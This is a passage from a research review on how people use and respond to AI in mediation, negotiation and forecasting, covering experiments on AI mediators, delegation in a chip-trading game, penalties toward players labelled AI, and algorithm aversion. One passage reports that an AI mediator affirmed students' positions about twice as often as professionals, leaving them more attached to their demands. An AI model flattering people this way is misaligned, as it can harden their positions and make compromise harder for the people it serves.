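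An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, another online worker mediated 50, and the remaining 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most. For the AI mediator, a small GPT-5 model decided after each message whether to intervene, and a larger one wrote the mediator's message. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one dispute, it suggested a full refund if the buyer paid for return shipping and both sides posted neutral updates to their reviews. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to compromise.

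Another AI model rated the emotion in the sellers' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Average negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them, but did not fall reliably with human mediators. Sellers might have calmed down without help, since mediators tend to step in when tempers are high. Hale and Gratch checked this by identifying the points in the unmediated disputes where the AI would have intervened, and found no reliable fall there either. However, the emotion ratings are rough. They correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (0.58), but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

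The drop in negative emotion did not clearly lead to more settlements. The disputes ended without agreement 47.3% of the time with an AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one. Differences this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). If the true rates were 47% and 54%, a study would need roughly 800 sellers per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

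The evidence on joint gains is also weak. A mediator has more to offer when the two sides have different priorities, so Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI mediator's advantage over the human ones grew as priorities diverged. This interaction was only marginally significant for the two sides' combined points (p = 0.056). It was significant for sellers' points (p = 0.04) but not for buyers' (p = 0.16). The test left out disputes with no mediator, so even a clear result would not have shown that an AI mediator is better than none.

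Sellers learned only in the debriefing which of the other parties had been AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to a mediator they know is an AI. Knowing could matter, since people may make lower offers to a party they believe is an AI.

The human mediators were also untrained. A presenter at UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on trade law, pointed out that no study had compared AI with a professional mediator. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, have since compared the two in the talk a mediator has with one party before both sides meet. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with imaginary roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Their trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts on a five-point scale, from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a professional.

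But the AI affirmed what the students said about twice as often as the professionals did. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward, while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important. Students who become more attached to their demands may find it harder to compromise, though the experiment ended before anyone negotiated. Bergen and Kraus later reduced the excess affirmation by changing the AI's instructions.

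### Settlement plans drafted by AI

Hai Jin Park, a law professor and former judge in Seoul, studied court-attached mediation, in which the parties can reject the proposed settlement. In a web experiment with a thousand people in South Korea, she varied whether a chatbot acted as the mediator and whether AI or a person drafted the settlement plan.

*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), a talk abstract, reports that participants in an experiment were considerably sceptical of AI mediation at first, but notably less so after going through the process and reading the plan. They often judged AI-drafted plans to be fairer and more accurate than human-drafted ones. Yet neither the chatbot nor AI drafting significantly changed their willingness to accept the plan.

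In a later abstract under the same title, Park (2026) reports that perceptions of fairness and accuracy "fully mediated" acceptance, meaning that the AI-drafted plan affected acceptance only through those perceptions. The two abstracts can both be right, because people may be more willing to accept a plan they consider fairer even if the overall effect of AI authorship is too small or too variable to detect. Neither abstract gives effect sizes, so the overall effect could be close to zero or just imprecisely estimated.

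Park also found that a general explanation of the rules increased acceptance when a chatbot was the mediator, but an explanation of the particular case reduced it when a person had written the proposal. If a study compares an AI proposal that includes reasons with a human proposal that doesn't, a difference in acceptance could therefore come from the explanation rather than the AI.

*Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* is a registered field experiment involving real debts, whereas participants in a web experiment don't give up a real legal claim when they accept a plan. The field experiment's designers planned to introduce an AI prediction in a random half of 5,000 mediations over defaulted loans, typically of less than $10,000, in the first three months of 2025. They planned to measure the time and number of sessions each mediation took, how many cases settled, and debt collection. These outcomes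 could show whether the prediction changed what people did, but not what they thought of it.

### Endorsing a statement and accepting a settlement

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a system for finding common ground among people who disagree about a social or political question. As Bergen and Kraus describe it, a language model drafts several statements that might represent the group's view. A second model predicts how much each member would like each draft, and the system uses these predictions to rank the drafts.

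The UNCITRAL presentation reports that 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom preferred the AI-written statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The human mediators were untrained volunteers, so the AI might have a smaller advantage over a professional, or none.

People give up little when they endorse a statement. In a group that disagrees about raising the minimum wage, everyone might endorse a statement that workers deserve decent pay and that small firms need time to adjust, because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular wage. A settlement has to specify the amount. The landlord who accepted $270,000 gave up his claim to another $280,000, and better wording would not have reduced that loss.

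The 56% is also a share of individual preferences between two statements, whereas a settlement needs both parties to accept the same proposal. Each party compares the proposal with what they expect to get by refusing it, so a disputant may prefer an AI's proposal to a human mediator's and still reject it because they expect to win more in court.

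## Traders who could consult an AI or let it act for them

A disputant who receives a settlement proposal still has to accept or reject it. A person can also delegate that decision to an AI system, letting it make and answer offers on their behalf while they watch, without approving each step.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared delegation with two kinds of help that leave the person in charge. They recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips for money in groups of three, and analysed the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished.

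### The chip game

Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. The red, blue and purple chips are worth different amounts to different players, and each player knows only her own values.

In each of the game's three rounds, every player proposes one trade, naming how many chips of one colour she wants and how many of another colour she will give. The other two players privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. A player's gain is the increase in the total value of her chips.

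Suppose Ana values a blue chip at 80 cents and a red one at 30, while Ben values blue at 40 cents and red at 70. If Ana gives Ben one red chip for one blue chip, she gains 50 cents and he gains 30. If they swap seven for seven, she gains $3.50 and he gains $2.10. Ana can propose only three trades in the whole game, so she will miss most of the possible gains if she keeps to small swaps.

People often keep to small swaps. The comparison group without AI comes from an earlier experiment with the same game, *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its 72 all-human groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain, which a computer can calculate from everyone's values. The researchers attribute the shortfall to cautious trades and a norm of fairness that favours one-for-one swaps.

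Language models in the earlier experiment also made cautious proposals and did about as well as people. For the new experiment, the researchers instructed the AI to avoid very conservative trades. In simulations, groups of three AI players then achieved 59.5% of the maximum, about six percentage points more than people. The researchers call this superhuman, but if the margins of 2.4 points reported for the AI and human figures are standard errors, the lead could be due to chance.

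### One turn in each mode

Suppose it is Ana's turn to propose, and she has 60 seconds. She can always write an offer herself. If she uses the AI, what happens depends on which of the three modes is available in that game.

- **Advisor:** After about ten seconds, the AI recommends an offer, such as six red chips for six blue ones, and explains why. Ana can send it, change it or write her own.
- **Coach:** Ana first drafts an offer, perhaps one red chip for one blue. The AI comments on the draft, and might point out that few rounds are left and she could trade more chips. She then revises the offer or sends it as it is.
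- **Delegate:** The AI chooses an offer and sends it. Ana can read its reasons but cannot change or cancel the offer.

She has the same choice when another player makes her an offer. The Advisor recommends accepting or declining, the Coach comments on her intended answer, and the Delegate answers for her.

All three modes used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with nearly the same instructions. Each group played one game in each mode, in random order. The AI had the chip values of the player it was helping, so players could not justify overriding it by saying it lacked this information. Participants received $10 plus a bonus equal to their average gain over the three games, about $4.50.

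### Using the AI and preferring it

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who used the AI for at least one proposal | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Share of proposals made with the AI | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Share of responses made with the AI | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Players who would choose this mode for another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |

The remaining 21.4% of players said they would choose no AI at all.

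Players were more willing to delegate than their stated preferences suggest. More than twice as many preferred the Advisor as preferred the Delegate, yet they handed over nearly half of their proposals when they had a Delegate. Players could name only one favourite, so someone who chose the Advisor could still be fairly content to delegate. Their answers also had no effect on anyone's pay.

People who preferred the Advisor most often said that it improved their play. Another reason was control. One participant who loved the Advisor's help in complicated positions added, "I still have full control." People who preferred the Delegate mostly valued the reduced effort.

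Players who wanted no AI tended to say they wanted control or distrusted the AI. Before the game, they had rated their own ability lower (3.63 on a five-point scale) than other players rated theirs (4.00 to 4.25), so overconfidence does not explain their choice well. They also found the games less mentally demanding, so they may have felt less need for help.

Zhu and colleagues think algorithm aversion is the simplest explanation for the preference for the Advisor. The experiment can't establish this, because it offered no human adviser for comparison, and players who chose the Advisor were still choosing an algorithm. The preference does resemble a finding from forecasting that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output.

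Uncertainty about the AI could also explain this preference. The instructions deliberately did not mention that the AI had outperformed people in simulations, and players who don't know whether an AI is good have a sound reason to check its offers before sending them. Consistent with this, players who trusted AI more before the game used it more in all three modes, though the correlation was modest (about 0.25). Telling a random half of the players about the AI's record would show how much of the preference remains once they know.

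### How much delegation helped

Groups with access to the Delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the maximum gain than the earlier groups without AI (p = 0.033). Access to the Coach added 2.6 points and access to the Advisor added 0.6, but neither effect differed reliably from zero.

The Delegate result is also weaker than it first looks. The researchers compared three modes with the same baseline, which made it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. They used a standard correction that multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, which raises the Delegate's to 0.10. The paper therefore calls the gain suggestive.

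For a single player, access to the Delegate was worth 2.8% of the group's maximum (p = 0.067 before correction). Based on the number and value of the trades, that maximum averaged about $22 per group, so the gain was roughly 60 cents per game. Because the bonus was an average over three games, this added only about 20 cents to a player's pay. Giving up 20 cents to keep control of her own decisions is not clearly a mistake, and a player could not have known how much she was giving up.

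Zhu and colleagues also try to estimate the gain for players who delegated. They divide the 2.8 points by the 64.6% of players who used the Delegate for a proposal, which gives 4.3 points. That would be the effect of delegating if players who never delegated gained nothing from the Delegate's presence, but this is unlikely in a trading game, where one player's offers affect what the others can earn. The researchers acknowledge that the 4.3 points therefore mix the benefit of delegating with the benefit of having trading partners who delegate.

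The baseline comes from an earlier study, which adds further doubt. The researchers matched the recruitment, pay and rules, but they did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI, so the two samples may differ in unmeasured ways. Some of the apparent benefit of AI could also come from practice, if the baseline groups had less of it. Groups in the new study achieved 55.6% of the maximum in their first game and 61.1% in their third, whichever modes they played. That rise could be chance (p = 0.096), but it is about two-thirds the size of the Delegate effect.

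Comparing the three modes with each other avoids this problem, because the same people played all three in random order, but it gives no stronger evidence for delegation. In a supplementary model that accounts for how often players used the AI, individual gains did not differ reliably between Advisor and Delegate games (p = 0.28).

### Did people filter out the value of good proposals?

The Advisor and the Delegate ran on the same model, but only access to the Delegate seemed to help. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter". They argue that people in the Advisor and Coach games ignored good recommendations or made them more cautious, while the Delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

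The main evidence is the joint gain from completed trades (the proposer's gain plus the other player's). In Advisor games, trades that began with an AI-assisted proposal produced a joint gain of $3.20, compared with $2.68 for manual ones (p < 0.01). The differences in Coach and Delegate games were smaller and not reliable.

But a proposal creates value only if someone accepts it. The table adds the acceptance rates from the paper's appendix and multiplies the two figures to give the average joint gain per proposal. (The appendix describes these rates as how often AI users and non-users accepted offers from others. They match the paper's counts of completed trades only if they are the rates at which others accepted their proposals.)

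| Mode | Proposal | Accepted | Joint gain per completed trade | Joint gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | AI-assisted | 40.3% | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Advisor | Manual | 49.8% | $2.68 | $1.33 |
| Coach | AI-assisted | 52.8% | $2.90 | $1.53 |
| Coach | Manual | 49.6% | $2.75 | $1.36 |
| Delegate | AI-assisted | 45.9% | $3.29 | $1.51 |
| Delegate | Manual | 50.7% | $3.11 | $1.58 |

The Advisor's proposals led to better trades when they succeeded but failed more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This could by itself explain why access to the Advisor added almost nothing. But players chose when to ask for help, and if they asked mostly in difficult positions, these averages may understate how good the Advisor's proposals were.

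The filter explanation also fits poorly with what players did to the Advisor's proposals. They sent 70.6% of them unchanged. When they made changes, they reduced the size of the trade in 49.1% of cases and increased it in 37.1%, for an average reduction of 0.58 chips. AI-assisted proposals typically involved 12 or 13 chips, so these edits can't have removed much value. Players also used the Advisor for a larger share of their proposals than they did the Delegate, so they didn't ignore it more.

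Nearly nine-tenths of the Delegate games' lead over the Advisor games came from trades that people proposed without any help. These manual trades produced a total of about $578 in the Delegate games and $420 in the Advisor games. AI-assisted trades produced about $526 in the Delegate games and $506 in the Advisor games.

The term "filter" describes the Coach better. Only 30.5% of users changed their offer after reading its feedback, and they kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time. Even so, coached proposals did slightly better on average than manual ones.

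Zhu and colleagues suggest that manual proposals did better in games with a Delegate because of a spillover, in which the Delegate's larger offers improved trading for the whole group. Players who never used the Delegate for a proposal earned 21.6% more than the baseline, and slightly more than those who used it. In the first version of the paper, the researchers treated this as a benefit of other people's delegation and attributed about half of the Delegate's advantage to spillovers.

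The paper's latest version is rightly more cautious. The difference from the baseline was not statistically reliable (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and the players who declined to delegate may have been better traders to begin with. Advisor games had almost as many completed AI-assisted trades as delegation games, of almost the same value, but non-users in advisor games earned no more than the baseline. Players did not earn reliably more when their trading partners used the AI more often (p = 0.44).

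Time pressure is another possible explanation. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond. An Advisor user then had to read the recommendation and decide whether to change it, while a Delegate user had nothing more to do. A Coach user had to draft an offer, wait, read the comments and perhaps redraft, which the researchers estimate took 35 to 40 seconds in all. The delay may have discouraged people from using the Coach and made Advisor users hurry, but it does not explain why players used the Advisor more than the Delegate.

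Stopping the clock while the AI responds would remove this difference. Researchers could also require randomly chosen players to delegate on certain turns, to separate the effect of delegating from the choice to delegate. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise that would help test the value of control, in which the AI would announce its offer, wait perhaps 15 seconds, and send it unless the player objected. They have not tried it, and a player who feels obliged to check every offer would lose much of the convenience of delegating.

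### When the other side knows it is facing an AI

Players in the chip game could not tell whether an offer came from a person or an AI. Zhu and colleagues hid this so that players would judge offers on their merits, but warn that the benefits of delegation might disappear if people knew.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested how people treat a player they believe is an AI. They analysed data from 2,234 participants in the United States, who played ten rounds in groups of three. In each round, the group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start and lost value every second. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

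The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was human. Players did not know their own label, so being labelled AI gave them no reason to bargain differently.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled Human. The gap appeared from the first offers. An equal split would give each player four points, but when players labelled Human had one opponent of each kind, they initially offered 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI, keeping more than six for themselves.

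Players labelled AI were also part of the final agreement less often, in 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%. But exclusion accounted for only 29% of the gap in earnings. The rest came from smaller payments when they were included, and they earned less even in agreements that all three players accepted. The gap did not shrink reliably over the ten rounds, although players kept the same partners and could see how those partners behaved.

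Half of the groups read that the AI players were independent agents. The others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. If people shortchange an AI because they think nobody loses by it, they should treat a delegate better than an independent agent. People treated both worse than humans, with a gap of £0.160 for independent agents and £0.148 for supposed delegates. The difference between the two gaps is well within chance, but the confidence interval is wide enough that describing the AI as a delegate could have cut the gap by about half or widened it by nearly as much.

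The deception seems to have worked for most people. The researchers excluded those who could not recall their opponents' labels, and only 9.2% of the rest said afterwards that they had doubted the AI players were real. But many people dropped out, and the paper does not report whether dropout differed between the labels.

An 18% penalty is about as large as the Delegate's estimated benefit in the chip game, which was about 16% over the baseline for individual players. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading because the games create different incentives. When three people divide 12 points, every point withheld from an AI is available to someone else. In the chip game, Ben would lose $2.10 if he refused a good trade because an AI proposed it. People may therefore penalise AI less in negotiations where both sides have much to gain, but neither experiment tests this.

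### Bargaining with an actual AI

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a real AI opponent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Seventy-eight people at the University of Osaka played ten rounds, each time dividing 100 points with another player. The first player makes an offer. If the second player rejects it, he makes a counteroffer, and if the first player rejects that, she makes a final offer. At each new stage, points fall to 60% of their previous value for the first player and 40% for the second.

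Working backwards from the last stage shows that the first player has a strong position. At that stage, she can claim nearly all 100 points, which are worth 36 to her after two reductions. At the second stage, the second player must offer her 60, which is also worth 36 after one reduction. That leaves him 40 points, worth 16 after his own reduction. If both players care only about their own earnings, she should open by offering him about 16, and he should accept.

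Almost nobody offered so little. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI. Participants proposed an equal split to a person in 27 of 130 cases and to the AI in 9 of 130.

Participants accepted low offers from the AI about as often as those from people (86.0% and 85.3% of offers below 50 points, respectively). The same person may therefore offer an AI less than they would offer a person, but be no more likely to reject a low offer from it.

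A third group also faced the AI, but the AI's earnings could go to another participant. They accepted 97.6% of the AI's low offers. Their opening offers averaged 38.3 points, almost the same as offers to an AI whose earnings benefited no one. Fu and colleagues suggest that rejecting an offer makes the harm to another person more obvious. The person making the first offer has a strong position and may not want to give it up.

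The number of offers makes these results look more certain than they are. Each condition had only 26 participants, who made repeated decisions, and the simple test of acceptance rates treated every decision as independent. Participants also had to infer from the rule for their own pay that the AI's earnings could benefit someone else, because the instructions did not state this directly. Many who understood the rule said it had little influence on their decisions.

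In both experiments, participants made lower opening offers to an AI, even when a person stood to gain from its earnings. If that holds in practice, someone who sends an AI to negotiate may start from a worse position, whether or not the other side later accepts the AI's proposals.

### Why an AI opponent is different from an AI adviser

Ana has to judge whether following the Advisor's recommendation would leave her better off. The Advisor was instructed to maximise her gain, so if she rejects a good recommendation, she loses by her own measure. When the AI is her opponent, its offers serve the opponent's interests. Ana may think it is an excellent negotiator and still offer it as little as she can, perhaps because she expects it to accept less than a person would or feels no guilt about leaving it with less.

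A low offer to an AI is therefore not a low weight on its advice, and the 18% gap is not a measure of algorithm aversion in the usual sense. (An AI mediator is a different case again, since both sides have to believe that it favours neither.)

Both reactions matter when a person decides whether to delegate. With an Advisor, the offer goes out under her own name, and the other side may never learn that an AI helped write it. With a Delegate that must identify itself, she has to weigh how well it bargains against how others will treat it. Players in the chip game did not face this trade-off, because nobody could see who had delegated. Outside the laboratory, it could be a good reason to prefer an Advisor, even for someone who believes the AI negotiates better than she does.

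## Forecasters who see an algorithm make mistakes

Unlike players in the chip game, who had little way of telling how good the AI was, forecasters eventually learn the outcome and can often see how far off each prediction was. Even the best model will often be wrong about something that is hard to predict, so anyone who uses one for long will see it make mistakes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people to find out how they react.

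### Choosing between oneself and a model

In three of the experiments, participants played business school admissions officers. They read application data on real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among their classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

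The first experiment began with unpaid practice. One group forecast the success of 15 students and learned the true result after each. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third group made its own forecasts and also saw the model's. A fourth group skipped the practice.

All participants then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts for ten new students or the model's. They had to use the same source for all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

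Most people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model. People who had seen them were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen their own errors, which were usually larger. The last column of the table shows how much less often people chose the model if they had seen both sets of forecasts than if they had not seen the model's. These gaps are approximations derived from the paper's test statistics.

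| Task and alternative to the model | Average error (model / human) | Average bonus (model / human) | Drop in choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, oneself | 22.1 / 26.6 percentiles | $1.78 / $1.38 | about 40 points |
| Students, another participant | 22.0 / 26.6 percentiles | $1.79 / $1.38 | about 24 points |
| Airlines, oneself (410 people) | 4.5 / 8.9 ranks | $0.48 / $0.31 | about 13 points |
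| Airlines, oneself (1,036 people) | 4.3 / 8.3 ranks | $0.49 / $0.30 | about 15 points |

In the first experiment, participants who chose their own forecasts over the model's lost about 40 cents of an expected $1.78. Seeing the forecasts changed the choice of only about 40 in 100 participants, so it reduced expected earnings by about 16 cents per participant on average.

Judged by the bonus they could earn, participants used the model too little, but some had a decent reason. In the first experiment, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts had not seen the model outperform them. Excluding those 29 reduces the gap from about 40 points to about 33. In the smaller airline experiment, excluding the equivalent group leaves a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11), though the larger experiment still shows a clear effect.

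### What people learned from the errors

Seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's confidence in it. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7, whether or not they had seen how well they performed. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

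Part of this loss of confidence was a sensible correction. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only six perfectly. People who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, which was closer but still far too high. People's expectations of their own forecasts also fell by about half, from 17 perfect forecasts to 8 or 9, when the real figure was about two.

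People had become more realistic about both forecasters, and on average they still expected the model to do better, but those who had seen it perform were less willing to bet on it. Among participants who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

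Another of the experiments showed that people's confidence in themselves also affects whether they choose the model. When participants were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5, fewer chose the model. Their confidence in the model was about the same, but they were more confident in themselves because the target was easier to hit.

### Why other experiments find the opposite

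*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people, but professional forecasters were an exception. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that experts show less of this preference than laypeople, and that this makes their forecasts less accurate.

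The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and her co-authors did not first show people the algorithm's mistakes, so their participants were in much the same position as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who skipped the practice. Most of that group chose the model.

The experiments also measured different things. Suppose a woman would give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and another person's a weight of 0.3. If she can revise her estimate after seeing the advice, she shows algorithm appreciation, because she gives the algorithm more weight than the person. If she has to choose between her own forecast and the algorithm's, she may well pick her own, which has a weight of 0.6, and so seem averse to algorithms.

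Someone who prefers her own forecast to a model's may simply prefer her own opinion to anyone else's. Logg and her co-authors found that algorithm appreciation weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. To separate this preference from a dislike of algorithms, researchers have to compare the algorithm with another person. Dietvorst and colleagues did so in one experiment. Participants seemed more willing to bet on the model, but seeing its forecasts still discouraged many of them from doing so. This is their best evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the participant's ego was not involved.

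Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people also rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, credit Castelo and colleagues with another finding, that people who know an AI performs better are often indifferent between its advice and a human's.

Dietvorst and colleagues collected ratings that fit this pattern. Participants compared humans with the model on a scale where 3 meant equally good. They gave humans about 3.5 for treating each student individually but 2.9 for treating each state individually. Seeing the model's errors also put fewer people off using it in the airline task than in the student task. However, the model outperformed humans by much more in the airline task, which could also explain the difference.

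In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, published in *Psychological Bulletin*, Qin and colleagues found that people tend to prefer AI to humans when they believe the AI is more capable and think the decision does not need to be tailored to the individual. If either condition is missing, people tend to prefer a human. This could help reconcile the earlier experiments, because a person who watches a model miss by 20 percentiles may stop believing it is more capable than a human and could then prefer the human for the same task.

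### The right to adjust a forecast

People may accept an imperfect model more readily if they can correct it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this by asking people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants knew that the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles. Some had to choose between using all 20 of its forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Another group could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles if they chose the model, and another could replace ten of the 20 forecasts with their own.

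An earlier, longer manuscript of the paper gives results for this experiment and two others. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows how many people chose the model under each rule.

| Task | No changes | Small changes to any forecast | Any changes to half of the forecasts |
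|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% | 77% |
| Test scores, online | 47% | 68–71% | not tested |
| Bicycle rentals, online | 51% | 74% | not tested |

How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In the online test-score experiment, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and 68% when the limit was two. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than the limit. Those allowed ten percentiles moved them by an average of five.

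Letting people make small adjustments also led to better forecasts, mainly because more people used the model. In the bicycle experiment, the model's average error was about 80 bicycles. The group that could not adjust the model's forecasts had an average error of 128, which implies that the people who rejected the model had an average error of about 179. If another 23% of participants switched from their own forecasts to the model's, the group's average error would fall by about 23 bicycles. The group that could make small changes had an average error of 110, or about 19 less. Greater use of the model can therefore account for the whole improvement, and the adjustments themselves probably made the forecasts slightly worse.

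Larger changes to a model's forecasts can cancel the benefit of letting people adjust them. In the airline experiment, people who could overrule half of the forecasts chose the model as often as those who could make small changes to all of them, and more often than those who couldn't change any. But their forecasts were no better than that last group's.

A third group in the bicycle experiment saw all of the model's forecasts and could change them freely. Their average error was 100, better than most people managed alone but worse than the model's 80. Some participants did benefit from combining the model's forecasts with their own judgment. Of the 68 participants across the whole experiment who beat the model, 67 had access to its forecasts.

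Letting people adjust forecasts also seems to help after they have seen the results. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. After receiving feedback, participants whose adjustments were limited also performed better than those who could adjust freely.

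This desire for control extends to human forecasts. In a supplementary study, people were more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them. The preference for an Advisor over a Delegate in the chip game may also come partly from a general wish to make the final decision.

### Explaining the model and showing where it fails

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the model more readily if they understood it. They showed half the participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected its forecasts. In the groups that had to choose, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs used the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The average error across all groups was 108.8 with the graphs and 115.9 without them. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

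The graphs may still have had a small effect, but the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect it reliably. Participants also saw the graphs before making their predictions and may have paid little attention to them. An explanation of a particular forecast might be more useful, because it could help someone decide whether to change it.

Users may benefit more from knowing when a model is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether various Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants received predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of 40 cases. Some also saw its confidence in each prediction, and others saw its past accuracy for similar people.

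| Information given | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw only the AI's prediction did slightly worse than the AI alone, which was 80% accurate. Those who also saw its confidence did slightly better, getting about one more answer in 40 right. After every answer they learned whether they were right, so they had seen the AI make mistakes, but they could still use it well.

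The evidence for this improvement is modest. The last two groups in the table did reliably better than people without AI, but Behzad and colleagues collected the unaided group's data in a separate batch, so some of the gain could reflect differences between the participants. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the 3.5-point advantage of seeing confidence over seeing only the prediction is borderline statistically significant.

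Showing people an AI's confidence can also mislead them. The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that it showed low confidence in four and high confidence in the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the AI's confidence were less likely to follow its low-confidence mistakes but more likely to follow its high-confidence ones. Showing the figures for similar people had the same two effects. Information about an AI's weaknesses improves decisions only if it is accurate often enough, and in this study the researchers set how often it was accurate.

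### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI could also withhold its advice when it is unsure. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to this in an online experiment with 455 participants. Participants made eight personal finance decisions each, on subjects such as credit cards and retirement planning. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read advice written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their answer.

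One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it judged it helpful, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers picked those two decisions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers compared how often people switched to the recommended option.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 38.2% in the group that always received advice and 53.3% in the group that sometimes didn't. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and the accuracy of their first answers did not explain the effect.

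The self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of the advice when they received it every time. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later. In the other group, acceptance rose from 60.6% before the first missing recommendation to 67.2% afterward. Participants never learned whether the AI was right, so seeing it make mistakes cannot explain the decline. But these figures come from only 182 decisions, and the decline was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

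Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to less mental effort. The self-rated experts who sometimes received no advice rated their effort at 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6. In the researchers' model, however, this lower effort explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

Another possible cause is the advice the comparison group received in place of the missing recommendations. On two of the middle decisions, the AI recommended the other good option even if their first choice was good. This needless disagreement may have annoyed people who thought they knew the subject. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but with so few self-rated experts they could easily have missed one.

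There is stronger evidence that withholding advice increased acceptance than that it improved decisions. In an exploratory analysis, withholding advice improved the accuracy of self-rated experts' final answers relative to everyone else's (p = 0.036). But that analysis covered only the last two decisions, when everyone received advice, so it left out any harm from withholding good advice earlier. People also counted as accepting advice when they switched from one good option to the other, which didn't improve their decision.

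The AI's recommendations were always good, so the experiment can't show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice. A system that really abstained when its confidence was low would give better advice on average, but people would have to make some of the hardest decisions without its help.

### Regret and what colleagues do

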